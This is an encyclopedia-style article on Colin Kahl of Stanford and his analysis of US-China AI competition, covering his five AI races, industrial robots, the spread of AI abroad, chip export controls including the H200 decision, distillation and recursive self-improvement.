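# Colin Kahl at Stanford on AI and US National Security Strategy

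## Kahl's posts at Stanford and the Pentagon

Colin Kahl is an American political scientist who directs the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI), Stanford's center for research and teaching on world affairs. From April 2021 to July 2023 he was Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the official who leads the writing of US defense strategy. Since returning to Stanford, he has worked largely on how artificial intelligence affects the rivalry between the United States and China. He argues that the two countries are in several AI competitions at once, that the most advanced AI is a security danger as well as an advantage, and that controls on advanced chips protect the main American lead.

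Kahl's views are taken seriously in Washington mostly because of his Pentagon job. He oversaw the strategy that put China at the center of US military planning, and he now runs a large institute close to the companies that build AI. He also has a stake in the debate, because when he defends limits on chip sales to China, he is partly defending measures of the administration he served.

A few terms recur throughout Kahl's work. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed definition. Kahl uses it for AI as capable as top human experts across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and keeps "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses them. He explained this usage in Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a podcast interview for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a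 Washington think tank. *Compute* means the chips and data centers that train and run AI models, and *inference* means running a trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks. *Export controls* are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods to certain buyers or require a license for it. The goods here are AI chips, the memory that goes with them, and the machines that make chips.

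### First years at Stanford, 2018 to 2021

Kahl earned a doctorate at Columbia in 2000 with research on the causes of civil wars, then alternated between universities and government. Under President Obama, he was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for the Middle East (2009–2011) and national security adviser to Vice President Biden (2014–2017).

Kahl's job at Stanford began in January 2018, though Stanford's own pages give both 2017 and 2018 as the year he arrived. The Washington Free Beacon (2017) reported the appointment in September 2017. Kahl was the first Steven C. Házy Senior Fellow, an endowed chair at FSI, and was affiliated with its Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). According to CISAC, his plans included a book on US strategy in the Middle East and research on how emerging technologies affect nuclear rivalry. He also listed AI and autonomous systems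 among the subjects that scholars needed to examine.

Kahl became CISAC's co-director for the social sciences on September 1, 2018. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Colin H. Kahl to serve as CISAC co-director* names Amy Zegart as his predecessor and Rodney Ewing as his counterpart for science and engineering. Since 1983, one natural scientist or engineer and one social scientist have led the center together. Kahl left the post for the Pentagon in 2021, and Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear strategy, took over after an interim period.

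### The Pentagon and the "pacing challenge"

Congress created the position of Under Secretary of Defense for Policy in 1978. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the under secretary's office is involved in nearly every stage of military planning. Its staff write the National Defense Strategy, turn it into yearly budget guidance for the armed services, and review commanders' plans for possible wars. They also represent the department at the National Security Council and in talks on defense agreements. The president appoints the under secretary from civilian life, with the Senate's consent. The Freeman Spogli Institute ranks the job as the Pentagon's third-highest civilian post. Elbridge Colby now holds the position, which has been renamed Under Secretary of War for Policy, according to the Department of War's *Elbridge A. Colby*.

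Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine during Kahl's term, and he helped secure more than $40 billion in US security assistance for Ukraine. His office also drafted the Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons. But the Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy*, released in full on October 27, 2022, is the most important document for his later work on AI.

The strategy named China as the department's "pacing challenge." In the Chivvis and Kahl interview, Kahl defines this as the military challenge against which the Pentagon has to pace its progress. In other words, planners judge whether US forces are good enough, and improving fast enough, by comparing them with Chinese forces. The strategy based the label on China's effort to reshape the Indo-Pacific region and the international system to suit its own preferences, and on a military buildup that had touched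 nearly every branch of the Chinese armed forces and aimed to offset American strengths.

Russia, then fighting the largest war in Europe since 1945, was instead labeled an "acute threat." Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told reporters that the word "acute" was chosen carefully because Russia was dangerous but could not systemically challenge the United States over the long term, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In planning to deter aggression and prepare to win a war, the Department of Defense put the China challenge in the Indo-Pacific ahead of the Russia challenge in Europe, according to its *NDS Fact Sheet*.

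The drafters called conflict with China "neither inevitable nor desirable" and said they aimed for favorable terms of interaction with Beijing and cooperation on common problems. Kahl took a similar position in 2025.

The strategy offered less on AI than its later reputation might suggest. The department promised to fund research in fields such as directed energy and hypersonic weapons, but in AI and autonomy it planned to be a "fast-follower" where the market was already driving commercial development. Under that approach, the quality of the military's AI depends heavily on how well American companies do, so commercial competition with Chinese firms becomes a defense matter.

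### The return to Stanford

Kahl resumed the Házy fellowship on July 17, 2023, after two years of leave, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Colin Kahl Returns to Stanford FSI Following Service at Pentagon*. He also became faculty director of CISAC's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. Stanford named him director of FSI on November 13, 2025, according to Stanford Report's *Colin Kahl named director of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies* (2025). His term began on January 1, 2026, when he succeeded Michael McFaul, who had led FSI since 2015. FSI's current biography still lists him as head of the technology program.

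In *Beginning a New Chapter at the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies*, Kahl linked his AI research directly to two issues he had dealt with at the Pentagon, rapid technological change and sharper competition with China. He disagreed with Henry Kissinger's view that high office uses up intellectual capital rather than creating it, since his own experience had been the reverse. He also promised to run FSI on nonpartisan lines, though this applies to the institute's management and does not make his own policy arguments neutral.

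Outside Stanford, he is a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution and a senior adviser at RAND, both large policy research organizations. The Brookings page *Colin Kahl* also lists a fellowship at Johns Hopkins, an advisory role at the firm Macro Advisory Partners, and a seat on the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board that ended in April 2025. At the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, he sits on the executive committee of a project on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems leaders would use to receive warning of an attack and order a response.

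The Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance studies how new technologies shift power between countries. One of its projects, DigiChina, has translated and explained Chinese technology policy documents since 2017. Another examines how people in defense and crisis management make decisions as machines supply more of the advice, and who is accountable for those decisions. The program also takes part in "Track II" exchanges, unofficial talks between experts from different countries.

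On June 17, 2026, for example, the program and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop for experts from industry, universities and civil society on "AI sovereignty," the wish of many governments to control how AI gets built and used within their borders. The Freeman Spogli Institute published the resulting memo, which is the joint work of the program and Carnegie, not a statement of Kahl's views.

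According to the memo, few governments aim for full self-sufficiency, which most people in the field think is out of reach. Governments generally want enough room to make their own choices, and are likely to combine guaranteed access to foreign models with some domestic capacity in case that access stops. Some have leverage over suppliers, such as critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market or valuable local data. This leverage may work only once, because a supplier that has been pressured will look for alternatives.

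Shared catastrophic risks received little attention in these debates. When the US government blocked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, the reaction abroad focused mainly on Washington holding a "kill switch," and much less on what the model could do. The memo discusses a possible bargain in which the United States would assure other countries of access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. Such a bargain faces serious obstacles, because many governments do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner, and a country with nothing Washington wants has little to bargain with. The memo also expresses doubt about the government's tools for promoting American AI abroad, including the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank. Kahl had urged Washington to rely on both seven months earlier.

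The memo draws on continuing research and expert discussion, not a survey of governments, so it is better evidence of how specialists see the problem than of how common each attitude is. It also leaves open the large question of whether a few frontier companies will pull far ahead of freely available models. If they do, an American-led system could become central to the world economy, but if the free models stay competitive, the frontier matters less to most countries.

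### Competition without an end state

Kahl's work on AI rests on his view of competition as a continuing effort to gain relative advantage, with no agreed end point. In the Chivvis and Kahl interview, which Carnegie published on November 21, 2025, he called competition "more verb than outcome." He traced the idea to the first Trump administration's strategy documents of 2017 and 2018, and saw the Biden administration's as largely a continuation. Both parties agree that the United States should compete hard with China ("maybe too much" of a consensus, he added), but there is no agreement on where the competition should lead.

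Kahl wanted the United States to stay in control of its own destiny and protect its security, prosperity and way of life, a more modest goal than victory over China. He assumed that China would remain a great power under a government the United States dislikes. China has about a fifth of the world's people and a state he described as authoritarian but very competent. He thought a policy that counted on driving such a country "into the abyss" was infeasible and probably reckless.

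He contrasted this with the position of Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, whom he called a friend. According to Kahl, Pottinger wants the end state that the diplomat George Kennan wanted for the Soviet Union in the 1940s: "bottle up the communist adversary and wait for them to collapse."

Pottinger's words mostly support this. He made the case with Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, part of which appears in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *No Substitute for Victory* (2024). They faulted the Biden administration for stressing "processes over outcomes," which nearly describes Kahl's view, and wanted the United States to win the competition rather than manage it. According to extracts in ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, winning meant that China's rulers would give up trying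 to prevail over the United States and its friends, and that the Chinese people would find inspiration to explore models of government that do not depend on repression. Pottinger and Gallagher also cited Kennan with approval.

They reject the label of regime change, however. In *The high cost of failing to contain China* (The Washington Post, 2024), they objected that they had explicitly disavowed such a policy. Elsewhere they borrowed a line from the historian Richard Pipes about "letting Communism subvert itself." Still, according to Rush Doshi, a China specialist who had just left Biden's National Security Council staff, their essay defined victory as a China "free from communist dictatorship." Kahl's summary of their goal is therefore roughly right, but it leaves out that Pottinger expects pressure to be useful well before any collapse, because a weaker Chinese Communist Party would be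 easier to deal with.

The two sides disagree most about what makes such regimes aggressive. Pottinger and Gallagher hold that with Marxist-Leninist dictatorships, "the more comfortable they are, the more aggressive they become." Doshi thinks leaders have little reason to hold back if they believe Washington wants to end their rule. Kahl shares his fear of stumbling into a catastrophic war. Both sides draw on the Cold War, but the economic figures do little to resolve the disagreement. Pottinger and Gallagher noted that the CIA put the Soviet economy of the mid-1970s at 57 percent of the American one, not far below the 65 percent they gave for China. Doshi cited the fact that China had passed 60 percent as a reason not to bet on its collapse, and added that China is far stronger in industry and technology than the Soviet Union was.

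Kahl's caution seems safer if collapse is unlikely and war would be enormously destructive, but it leaves him open to the complaint about process. A government that competes without an end state needs some other way to tell whether it is doing well, and "remaining in control of our own destiny" is hard to measure. This is even harder in AI because the frontier keeps moving. When Chivvis raised this, Kahl agreed and suggested that a race *toward* the frontier might be a better phrase than a race *to* it.

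## Five AI races between the United States and China, 2025

Kahl brought this view of open-ended competition to AI in two essays in 2025. The first, *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January, as Donald Trump returned to office. According to its subtitle, Trump should build on Biden's work to stay ahead of China. Kahl wrote that a growing number of experts thought AGI might soon speed up scientific discovery, raise productivity and help with hard national security problems. He compared such systems to "millions of brilliant minds" working tirelessly at machine speed. He thought the United States had "no time to spare" and needed a global strategy.

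That title still referred to a single race, but by July Kahl thought this was wrong. He wrote *The Real AI Race*, also in *Foreign Affairs*, with Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks. The essay opens with the talk of winning then common in Washington. Trump had signed an order to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, had cited the race to justify selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

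### Why Kahl and Mitre count five

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, their summary of the essay, Kahl and Mitre object that people in Washington usually use "the AI race" to mean a sprint to AGI. They count at least five races: to innovate, to bring AI into national security agencies, to adopt it across the economy, and to supply it to the rest of the world, plus a "race to the bottom" in which rivals cut corners on safety. They think the United States has a narrow lead in the first and a far more precarious position in the other four.

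American companies lead Chinese ones in innovation by months, partly because of export controls on chips. Kahl and Mitre call this lead fragile. Chinese developers are inventing their own methods as well as stealing American ones, and cuts to federal research funding could slow progress in the United States. As strong models become easier to get, being first may also matter less than using them well. Kahl and Mitre want the government to watch developments in Silicon Valley and China, make sure AI companies have enough computing power, data, talent and energy, enforce the chip controls strictly, and protect laboratories and data centers from spies.

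According to the paper, China has a structural advantage in national security because Beijing requires civilian technology companies to serve the military. American agencies are slow to buy technology, resist changes to how they work, and lack early access to the newest models. The paper proposes that the government and AI companies develop applications together, for example in cybersecurity and biodefense.

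Leading the race to the bottom benefits no one, so Kahl and Mitre recommend rehearsing AI disasters in simulations and cooperating with China on a narrow set of safety questions.

### Robots and factories

Kahl thinks the United States is most exposed in the economic race, particularly in manufacturing. American companies are strong in software, but a country also needs factories to turn better ideas into products such as new drugs and missiles. People sometimes call this step "turning bits into atoms," and Kahl said in the interview with him and Chivvis that it was where China was most likely to "completely eat our lunch."

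As evidence, Kahl cited the industrial robots each country installed in 2024, about 300,000 in China and 35,000 in the United States. He added that China had installed more than the rest of the world combined. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), the statistical yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics, confirms both points, though Kahl rounded the two figures up slightly. China's share of the world total was 54 percent.

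The gap has since grown. Robot installations rose 20 percent in China and 12 percent in the United States in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). China's share of world installations rose to 59 percent.

| Industrial robots | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Installed in 2024 | 295,045 | 34,164 |
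| Installed in 2025 | 354,000 | almost 38,500 |
| In operation in 2024 | 2,027,190 | 393,700 |
| Per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2025 | 193 | 323 |

The last row favors the United States. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania* reports, from the federation's newest data, that American factories have more robots per worker than Chinese ones. The United States ranks eighth in the world and China nineteenth. Kahl did not mention this. He worries mainly about how much each country can produce in total, which the raw counts measure better. But the race he describes is also about how widely companies adopt new technology, and there the United States is doing better than his figures suggest. Its advantage may not last, since China's robot density rose 147 percent between 2020 and 2025.

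A robot count also measures AI only indirectly, because a factory robot can repeat a fixed program without AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expects small Chinese AI applications to run or assist these machines without the huge amounts of compute that Western chatbots need. If so, China could do well in this race even with a shortage of advanced chips. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 steers AI research toward physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

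Kahl said that China already makes phones and electric cars in "dark factories," which need no lights because almost nobody works in them. He could imagine a future in which American companies sell AI services to most of the world while China uses AI for industrial production. This would deepen an existing division, in which the United States is strong in services such as finance and China is strong in manufacturing.

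To close the gap, Kahl and Mitre propose an "Industrial AI" initiative of tax credits and grants for AI and robotics in manufacturing, logistics and energy. This would probably help American factories sooner than American robot makers. The United States imports most of its robot hardware from Japan and Europe, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025), while Chinese companies supply more than half of their home market. A3, the North American automation industry's trade association, has also asked Congress for tax incentives, as well as retraining, and wants a federal mandate to buy domestic robots, the International Federation of Robotics reported in 2026. A3 has an obvious interest in the mandate, but it would address the reliance on imported robots, which tax credits alone would not.

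### Jobs and retraining

The economic race also depends on which country copes better when AI replaces workers. Kahl thinks Beijing is fairly comfortable with machines doing more of the work because China's population is aging and shrinking, though he admitted that it seems odd for a country of 1.3 billion people to want more robots. The robotics federation also expects labor shortages to keep driving Chinese demand for robots, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

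Kahl expected much more resistance in the United States. He said the jobs most at risk in the near term were entry-level office jobs, not the factory or driving jobs people usually associate with automation. AI models had become very good at coding, and even computer science graduates of the best universities were finding it harder to get a first job. He said he was no expert on domestic politics, but he expected AI and populism to come together in the 2028 presidential election.

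If Kahl is right that AI will replace office jobs first, China's aging population gives it less protection against job losses than his comparison with the United States suggests. A shortage of factory workers makes robots welcome, but it does little for a young Chinese graduate whose office job an AI model can do.

Kahl and Mitre want large retraining programs, updated labor laws and stronger unemployment benefits. In the interview, Kahl also wanted education to produce people "augmented by machines, not replaced by them." He complained that the country had no legislation on this and was not even discussing it. He feared that politicians would wait for the job losses and then act too late or do the wrong things in a crisis. He said the country had already spent more than a decade ignoring what social media was doing to young people.

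Retraining works only if a person using AI continues to do better than AI alone. Kahl treats this as something the country can bring about, but he also worries that his children will never be smarter than AI. If people stop adding much to what AI can do alone, workers would have to rely mainly on unemployment benefits, which he discussed far less than retraining.

### Supplying AI to the rest of the world

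The fourth race is over *diffusion*, the spread of a country's AI systems to other countries. These systems can include a whole *AI stack*, meaning the chips, data centers, cloud services, models and applications that an AI service needs. Kahl expects the biggest AI companies to become something like electric utilities for the world, so he cares whose equipment and models people use. If people used American ones, American companies would earn the money and the United States would gain influence.

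He also worries about the information people will get from Chinese models. The leading ones, he said, refuse or evade questions on subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, or repeat the Communist Party's position. A student who asks one about the South China Sea might not learn that in 2016 an international tribunal rejected the legal basis of China's claims there. Kahl had students in his class give their policy memos for a South China Sea crisis to one American and one Chinese model and ask how China would respond. The answers were "very different," he said, though a classroom exercise with two models cannot show how large or common such differences are. He was also concerned about surveillance, because China has built AI into "smart city" projects abroad, where it can help governments track people and may send data back to Beijing.

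Chivvis asked why it should matter to the United States whether Nigeria builds on American or Chinese AI. Kahl began by saying that if present trends continued in a straight line, Nigeria would have 800 million people in 2100 and China 700 million, and Africa would have as many people as Asia. He warned that this would probably not happen, but Africa will matter for trade, minerals and shipping routes even if its population grows more slowly. China has invested there for years, and the United States has invested too little.

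The American approach to spreading AI abroad is to build the best technology and let companies sell it wherever they find customers. Kahl thinks this will work in countries with a lot of money and energy, such as Saudi Arabia, in important suppliers such as Japan and Taiwan, and in countries with very large populations. It will work much less well in the poorest countries, which may have too few paying customers. Many also lack the power supply, fiber-optic cable and roads that a data center needs.

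By this reasoning, Nigeria is not the best example of the problem, because Kahl himself named it, along with India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, as a country big enough to attract investment. The case for public money is stronger in smaller and poorer countries, and in the parts of Nigeria that a commercial data center would not serve.

China can offer such countries what Kahl called "AI in a box." The models and chips may be second-best but are good enough for the buyer's needs, and Chinese companies can build the data center quickly. China can also provide a port, a power supply or a telephone network if the country needs one. The Chinese government uses its overseas infrastructure program, the Belt and Road Initiative, and that program's digital counterpart to subsidize projects that companies would not take on alone. Kahl expects Beijing to accept poor commercial returns in exchange for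 influence.

Kahl wanted Washington to keep its market approach rather than copy China, and to add public investment where companies will not invest. Ideally, he would combine AI exports with development aid, but he saw the Trump administration as hostile to aid, so he turned to two agencies it still liked: the Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, and the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries. He also praised a Trump executive order that encourages American companies to sell the layers of the AI stack as one package, and wanted the government to fund it fully. Kahl and Mitre's summary also proposes giving emerging markets access to American cloud computing. It does not estimate the cost of these measures, so it is hard to judge how far the plan could match Chinese subsidies.

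Chivvis objected that giving an authoritarian government the best American AI would make that government stronger. Kahl largely agreed. Authoritarian governments often depend on results for their legitimacy, so AI that improves public services might help them stay in power longer. They could also use American tools for propaganda or surveillance unless the companies set and enforced strong terms of service. But he was most concerned about AI as a direct tool of censorship, propaganda and surveillance, and he thought American companies were at least trying to build in free speech, privacy and balanced answers. He described American AI as a way to defend democracy rather than promote it.

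This reply is more convincing about ordinary users than about governments. Someone in an authoritarian country may well get a more honest answer from an American model. But that person's government could buy American computing power and use it to watch them, and only a company's terms of service would prevent this. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two of the customers Kahl expected to attract the most American investment, are monarchies without competitive national elections, so the problem affects some of the largest deals.

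Sacks, unlike Kahl, judges the entire competition by diffusion. In June 2025, he said winning means "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack," according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Kahl and Mitre quote another version of his definition, in which the United States is winning if 80 percent of the world uses American technology and losing if 80 percent uses Chinese technology.

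A market-share test is checkable, unlike Kahl's goal of "remaining in control of our own destiny." But the result depends on what one counts. A country might run a Chinese model on American chips in a locally owned data center, and measuring share by spending would give rich countries far more weight than measuring it by users. If Sacks means 80 percent of people, he has a strong reason to support Kahl's subsidies, because the market alone would leave out many of them. The United States could also pass this test while China pulled further ahead in manufacturing.

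### Is it a race at all?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, American law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) reject the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. They mainly object to using the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI companies. They argue that AI has no finish line, unlike the space race, which had a clear end when someone landed on the Moon. The only lasting way to win a military AI race would be to disable or subjugate the other side, which would be a catastrophe.

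Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader often helps its rivals catch up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers. The company said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson think the economic rewards for being first are weak as well, because customers can switch to a cheaper or more convenient model. If they are right, even an 80 percent market share might not last long.

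Kahl agrees with much of this. He had already accepted that the frontier keeps moving, and in *The Myth of the AI Race*, a later *Foreign Affairs* essay, he criticized the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor." Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) had similarly argued that the United States should act like a "strategic marathoner" and that widespread adoption would matter more than having the best model.

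Arbel and Tokson allow exceptions to their claim that knowledge leaks. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades because they depend on capital, industrial capacity and manufacturing skill that outsiders find hard to copy. This supports Kahl's concern about factories. If leads in models fade within months while industrial leads last, China's advantage in manufacturing could last longer than America's advantage in frontier models.

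Arbel and Tokson disagree with Kahl much more about the effects of racing. They believe that talk of a race helps create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. Such talk also gives companies an excuse to neglect safety. Kahl and Mitre are vulnerable to this criticism because they urge the United States to compete harder in four races while avoiding a fifth that the other four make more likely.

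Kahl had answered a version of the argument six months earlier, in the Carnegie interview. He said the race would be very hard to stop, even for someone who thinks it is a "self-fulfilling prophecy of disaster," because states compete for power and some of the world's richest companies compete for customers. He put the chance of a slowdown under Trump at zero. He proposed preparing for the consequences, above all job losses, while the competition continued.

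Part of this rivalry may be less natural than Kahl implies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations appears to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI. It includes RAND, where Mitre works and which Kahl advises, among the organizations involved. But Kahl and Mitre argue in their essay against an exclusive focus on AGI.

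Kahl is probably right that a change of language would not end the competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still compete for customers if nobody in Washington mentioned China, and Arbel and Tokson offer little evidence for their prediction that companies would then take more care over safety. But Kahl's argument is mostly about stopping or slowing AI, and Arbel and Tokson ask for less. They want the government to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as it does for drugs or cars, and they expect development to continue under such rules. Kahl's account of why states and companies race does not show that this would be impossible.

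## Divided AI leadership and the case for chip export controls, 2026

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, which Foreign Affairs published on January 12, 2026, Kahl called *asymmetric AI bipolarity* the most plausible outcome. In this alternative to a race with a single winner, the United States and China each lead in different parts of AI.

The essay develops Kahl's earlier argument that there are several AI races, and that a lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another. American companies have the best models and far more compute, but Chinese models are cheaper, and Kahl thought they were already nearly as good for everyday work such as translating documents or answering customers' questions. China could therefore do well abroad and in its own factories without catching up at the frontier.

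### The H200 decision

Kahl thought President Trump had made this outcome more likely. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. According to Kahl, the administration believed that selling "good enough" chips would earn money for American companies and strengthen American technical standards without endangering the country's lead in innovation.

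Kahl expected American chips to ease a shortage that was holding China back. He made this argument in a mid-2026 lecture at Stanford, but the only record is a rough machine transcript, so its wording and figures are uncertain. He said Chinese companies have the money and skill to build data centers all over the world, but not enough good chips to fill them. If Alibaba built a data center abroad with Nvidia chips and ran Chinese models in it, Nvidia would make a sale, but American chips would have made a Chinese AI stack possible. This is a good answer to people who, like Sacks, judge the competition by how widely American technology spreads.

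The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, eased its licensing policy for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip on January 13, 2026. A day later, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on both chips. The tariff covers chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the two measures together amount to a 25 percent export fee.

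A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing described the H200 as six times better than the best chip then available to China, probably meaning the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H200 has the same processor as Nvidia's 2022 H100, with more and faster memory. Kahl rates Huawei's best chip at 60 to 70 percent of an H100. If he is right, China would gain more from the number of H200s it could buy than from the quality of each one.

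China seems to have bought few H200s so far. Two months after Trump's announcement, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). *Export Controls*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says that Nvidia later received licenses for limited quantities but reportedly expected no meaningful shipments soon because both governments were restricting the trade. The decision has therefore hardly tested Kahl's prediction. Beijing's reluctance to buy also suggests that it values independence from American suppliers more than the administration assumed.

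### Machines, chips and memory

The controls apply at several points in the supply chain. The oldest one Kahl discusses covers extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print tiny circuits on silicon. Smaller circuits let a manufacturer fit more transistors on a chip, so the chip can do more calculations at once. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines, and restrictions that began in the first Trump administration keep them out of China. Kahl said in the Chivvis and Kahl interview that Chinese factories therefore cannot make chips below seven nanometers, an industry label for how advanced a manufacturing process is.

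A second set of rules covers finished chips. The Commerce Department has expanded them irregularly since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They bar Nvidia from selling its newer Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. The rules for weaker chips have kept changing. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, reversed that decision in the summer, and then allowed the much stronger H200. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, complained about this loss of clarity in testimony that the Hudson Institute published.

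The third control is on high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Even a fast processor is of little use for AI if it has to wait for data. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced memory shortly before it left office, and the Trump administration kept the restriction. This limits what China gains from making its own processors. Huawei has responded by developing its own memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

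### How far behind is China?

Kahl measures the frontier race by the quality of each country's models and by how much compute it has. His estimates have changed slightly over time.

| Kahl's estimate | US share of advanced compute | Chinese share | China's lag in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | about six months |
| January 2026 | roughly 70% | around 10% | no figure |
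| Mid-2026 | 70% | 10–15% | six to nine months |

Kahl put China's share of compute at 15 percent in November and 10 percent in January, but he measured it differently each time. In November, he counted compute located in the United States or run elsewhere by American cloud companies, while in January he counted what each country's companies controlled. The drop therefore does not show that China lost a third of its share in two months. In all three estimates, the United States has roughly five to seven times as much compute as China. For the lag of six to nine months, Kahl relied on tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office.

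The gap in chip production is much larger. Kahl said that Huawei would make "several hundred thousand" of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025 and that Nvidia would ship 7 million chips. Suppose Huawei made 500,000, a number assumed here for illustration, and each was worth 65 percent of an H100:

500,000 × 0.65 = 325,000 H100 equivalents

7,000,000 ÷ 325,000 ≈ 21.5

Even if every Nvidia chip were only as good as an H100, Nvidia's output would be more than twenty times Huawei's. But millions of Nvidia's chips were Blackwells, which Kahl rated at two to four times an H100. If half of Nvidia's 7 million chips were Blackwells, each equal to three H100s, the ratio would be about 43 to 1. The calculation leaves out other chipmakers in both countries and includes Huawei chips that may not be fully Chinese, since Kahl suspected that some of their processors were smuggled from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

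Nvidia sells to the whole world, which explains some of the difference between a twentyfold gap in production and a five- to sevenfold gap in compute. Much of the rest is probably due to foreign chips that Chinese companies bought before the rules tightened or smuggled in afterward. If so, China's present share of compute is larger than it could maintain on its own.

Huawei was still short of capacity in late 2026. At its annual conference in September, it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The chip is due in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best. Deng (2026) reported in June, in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, that Huawei and its rival Cambricon are taking over the Chinese market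 as Nvidia retreats. Some analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of that market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Even with that share, China could still have too few chips, because the market as a whole is short of them.

### How Chinese developers stay close

In his Stanford lecture, Kahl gave several reasons why Chinese developers do not trail by years despite having so little compute. Smugglers bring restricted chips into China, and he thought DeepSeek had probably trained its latest model partly on Nvidia hardware. Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, so they can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia that could not legally go to Shanghai. Their engineers have found ways to get more out of each chip, and they use *distillation*, which means training one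 model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Kahl said that Chinese companies do this with American models on an enormous scale. American companies treat it as theft and a breach of their terms of service, though he acknowledged the retort that those companies had trained their own models on other people's work.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot impressed Silicon Valley with its Kimi K3 model. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, soon accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models," and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, ChinaTechNews reported in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for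 distillation* (2026).

These accusations come from an American official and a competitor. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a group of Silicon Valley companies rejected the charge that Moonshot had built Kimi on stolen material and warned policymakers against treating distillation itself as theft, since every major lab uses it.

Smuggling, renting and distillation all depend on American technology, and only efficient algorithms are fully China's own. This helps Kahl explain how the controls can matter even though China stays close behind. It also makes his argument testable. If gaps in the rules keep Chinese developers within months of the frontier, closing those gaps should make the lag grow.

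### Would being first be decisive?

In July 2025, Kahl and Mitre thought being first "may not prove decisive." In the lecture a year later, Kahl described how being first could be decisive.

American companies hope to reach AGI through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does more and more of the work to improve AI. Engineers already have a model write code for its successor, then check the results and try again. If AI could do all of this without people, each improvement would help produce the next one faster than human researchers could. The process would need a great deal of compute, so the country with the most chips would benefit most. Kahl said that whoever first passed some threshold might have a profound advantage.

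This is hard to reconcile with asymmetric bipolarity. Kahl expects divided leadership because a lead in models does not automatically carry over to factories or foreign markets. But a model that improved itself quickly might design better robots, chips and manufacturing processes, and the lead could then spread. If it did, bipolarity would describe only the years before the threshold.

The two views are compatible if physical production stays slow. The United States could then pull far ahead in models while China kept its manufacturing lead for years. Nobody knows how much AI would speed up production, so Kahl's 2026 position makes more sense as a hedge between two possible futures than as a forecast.

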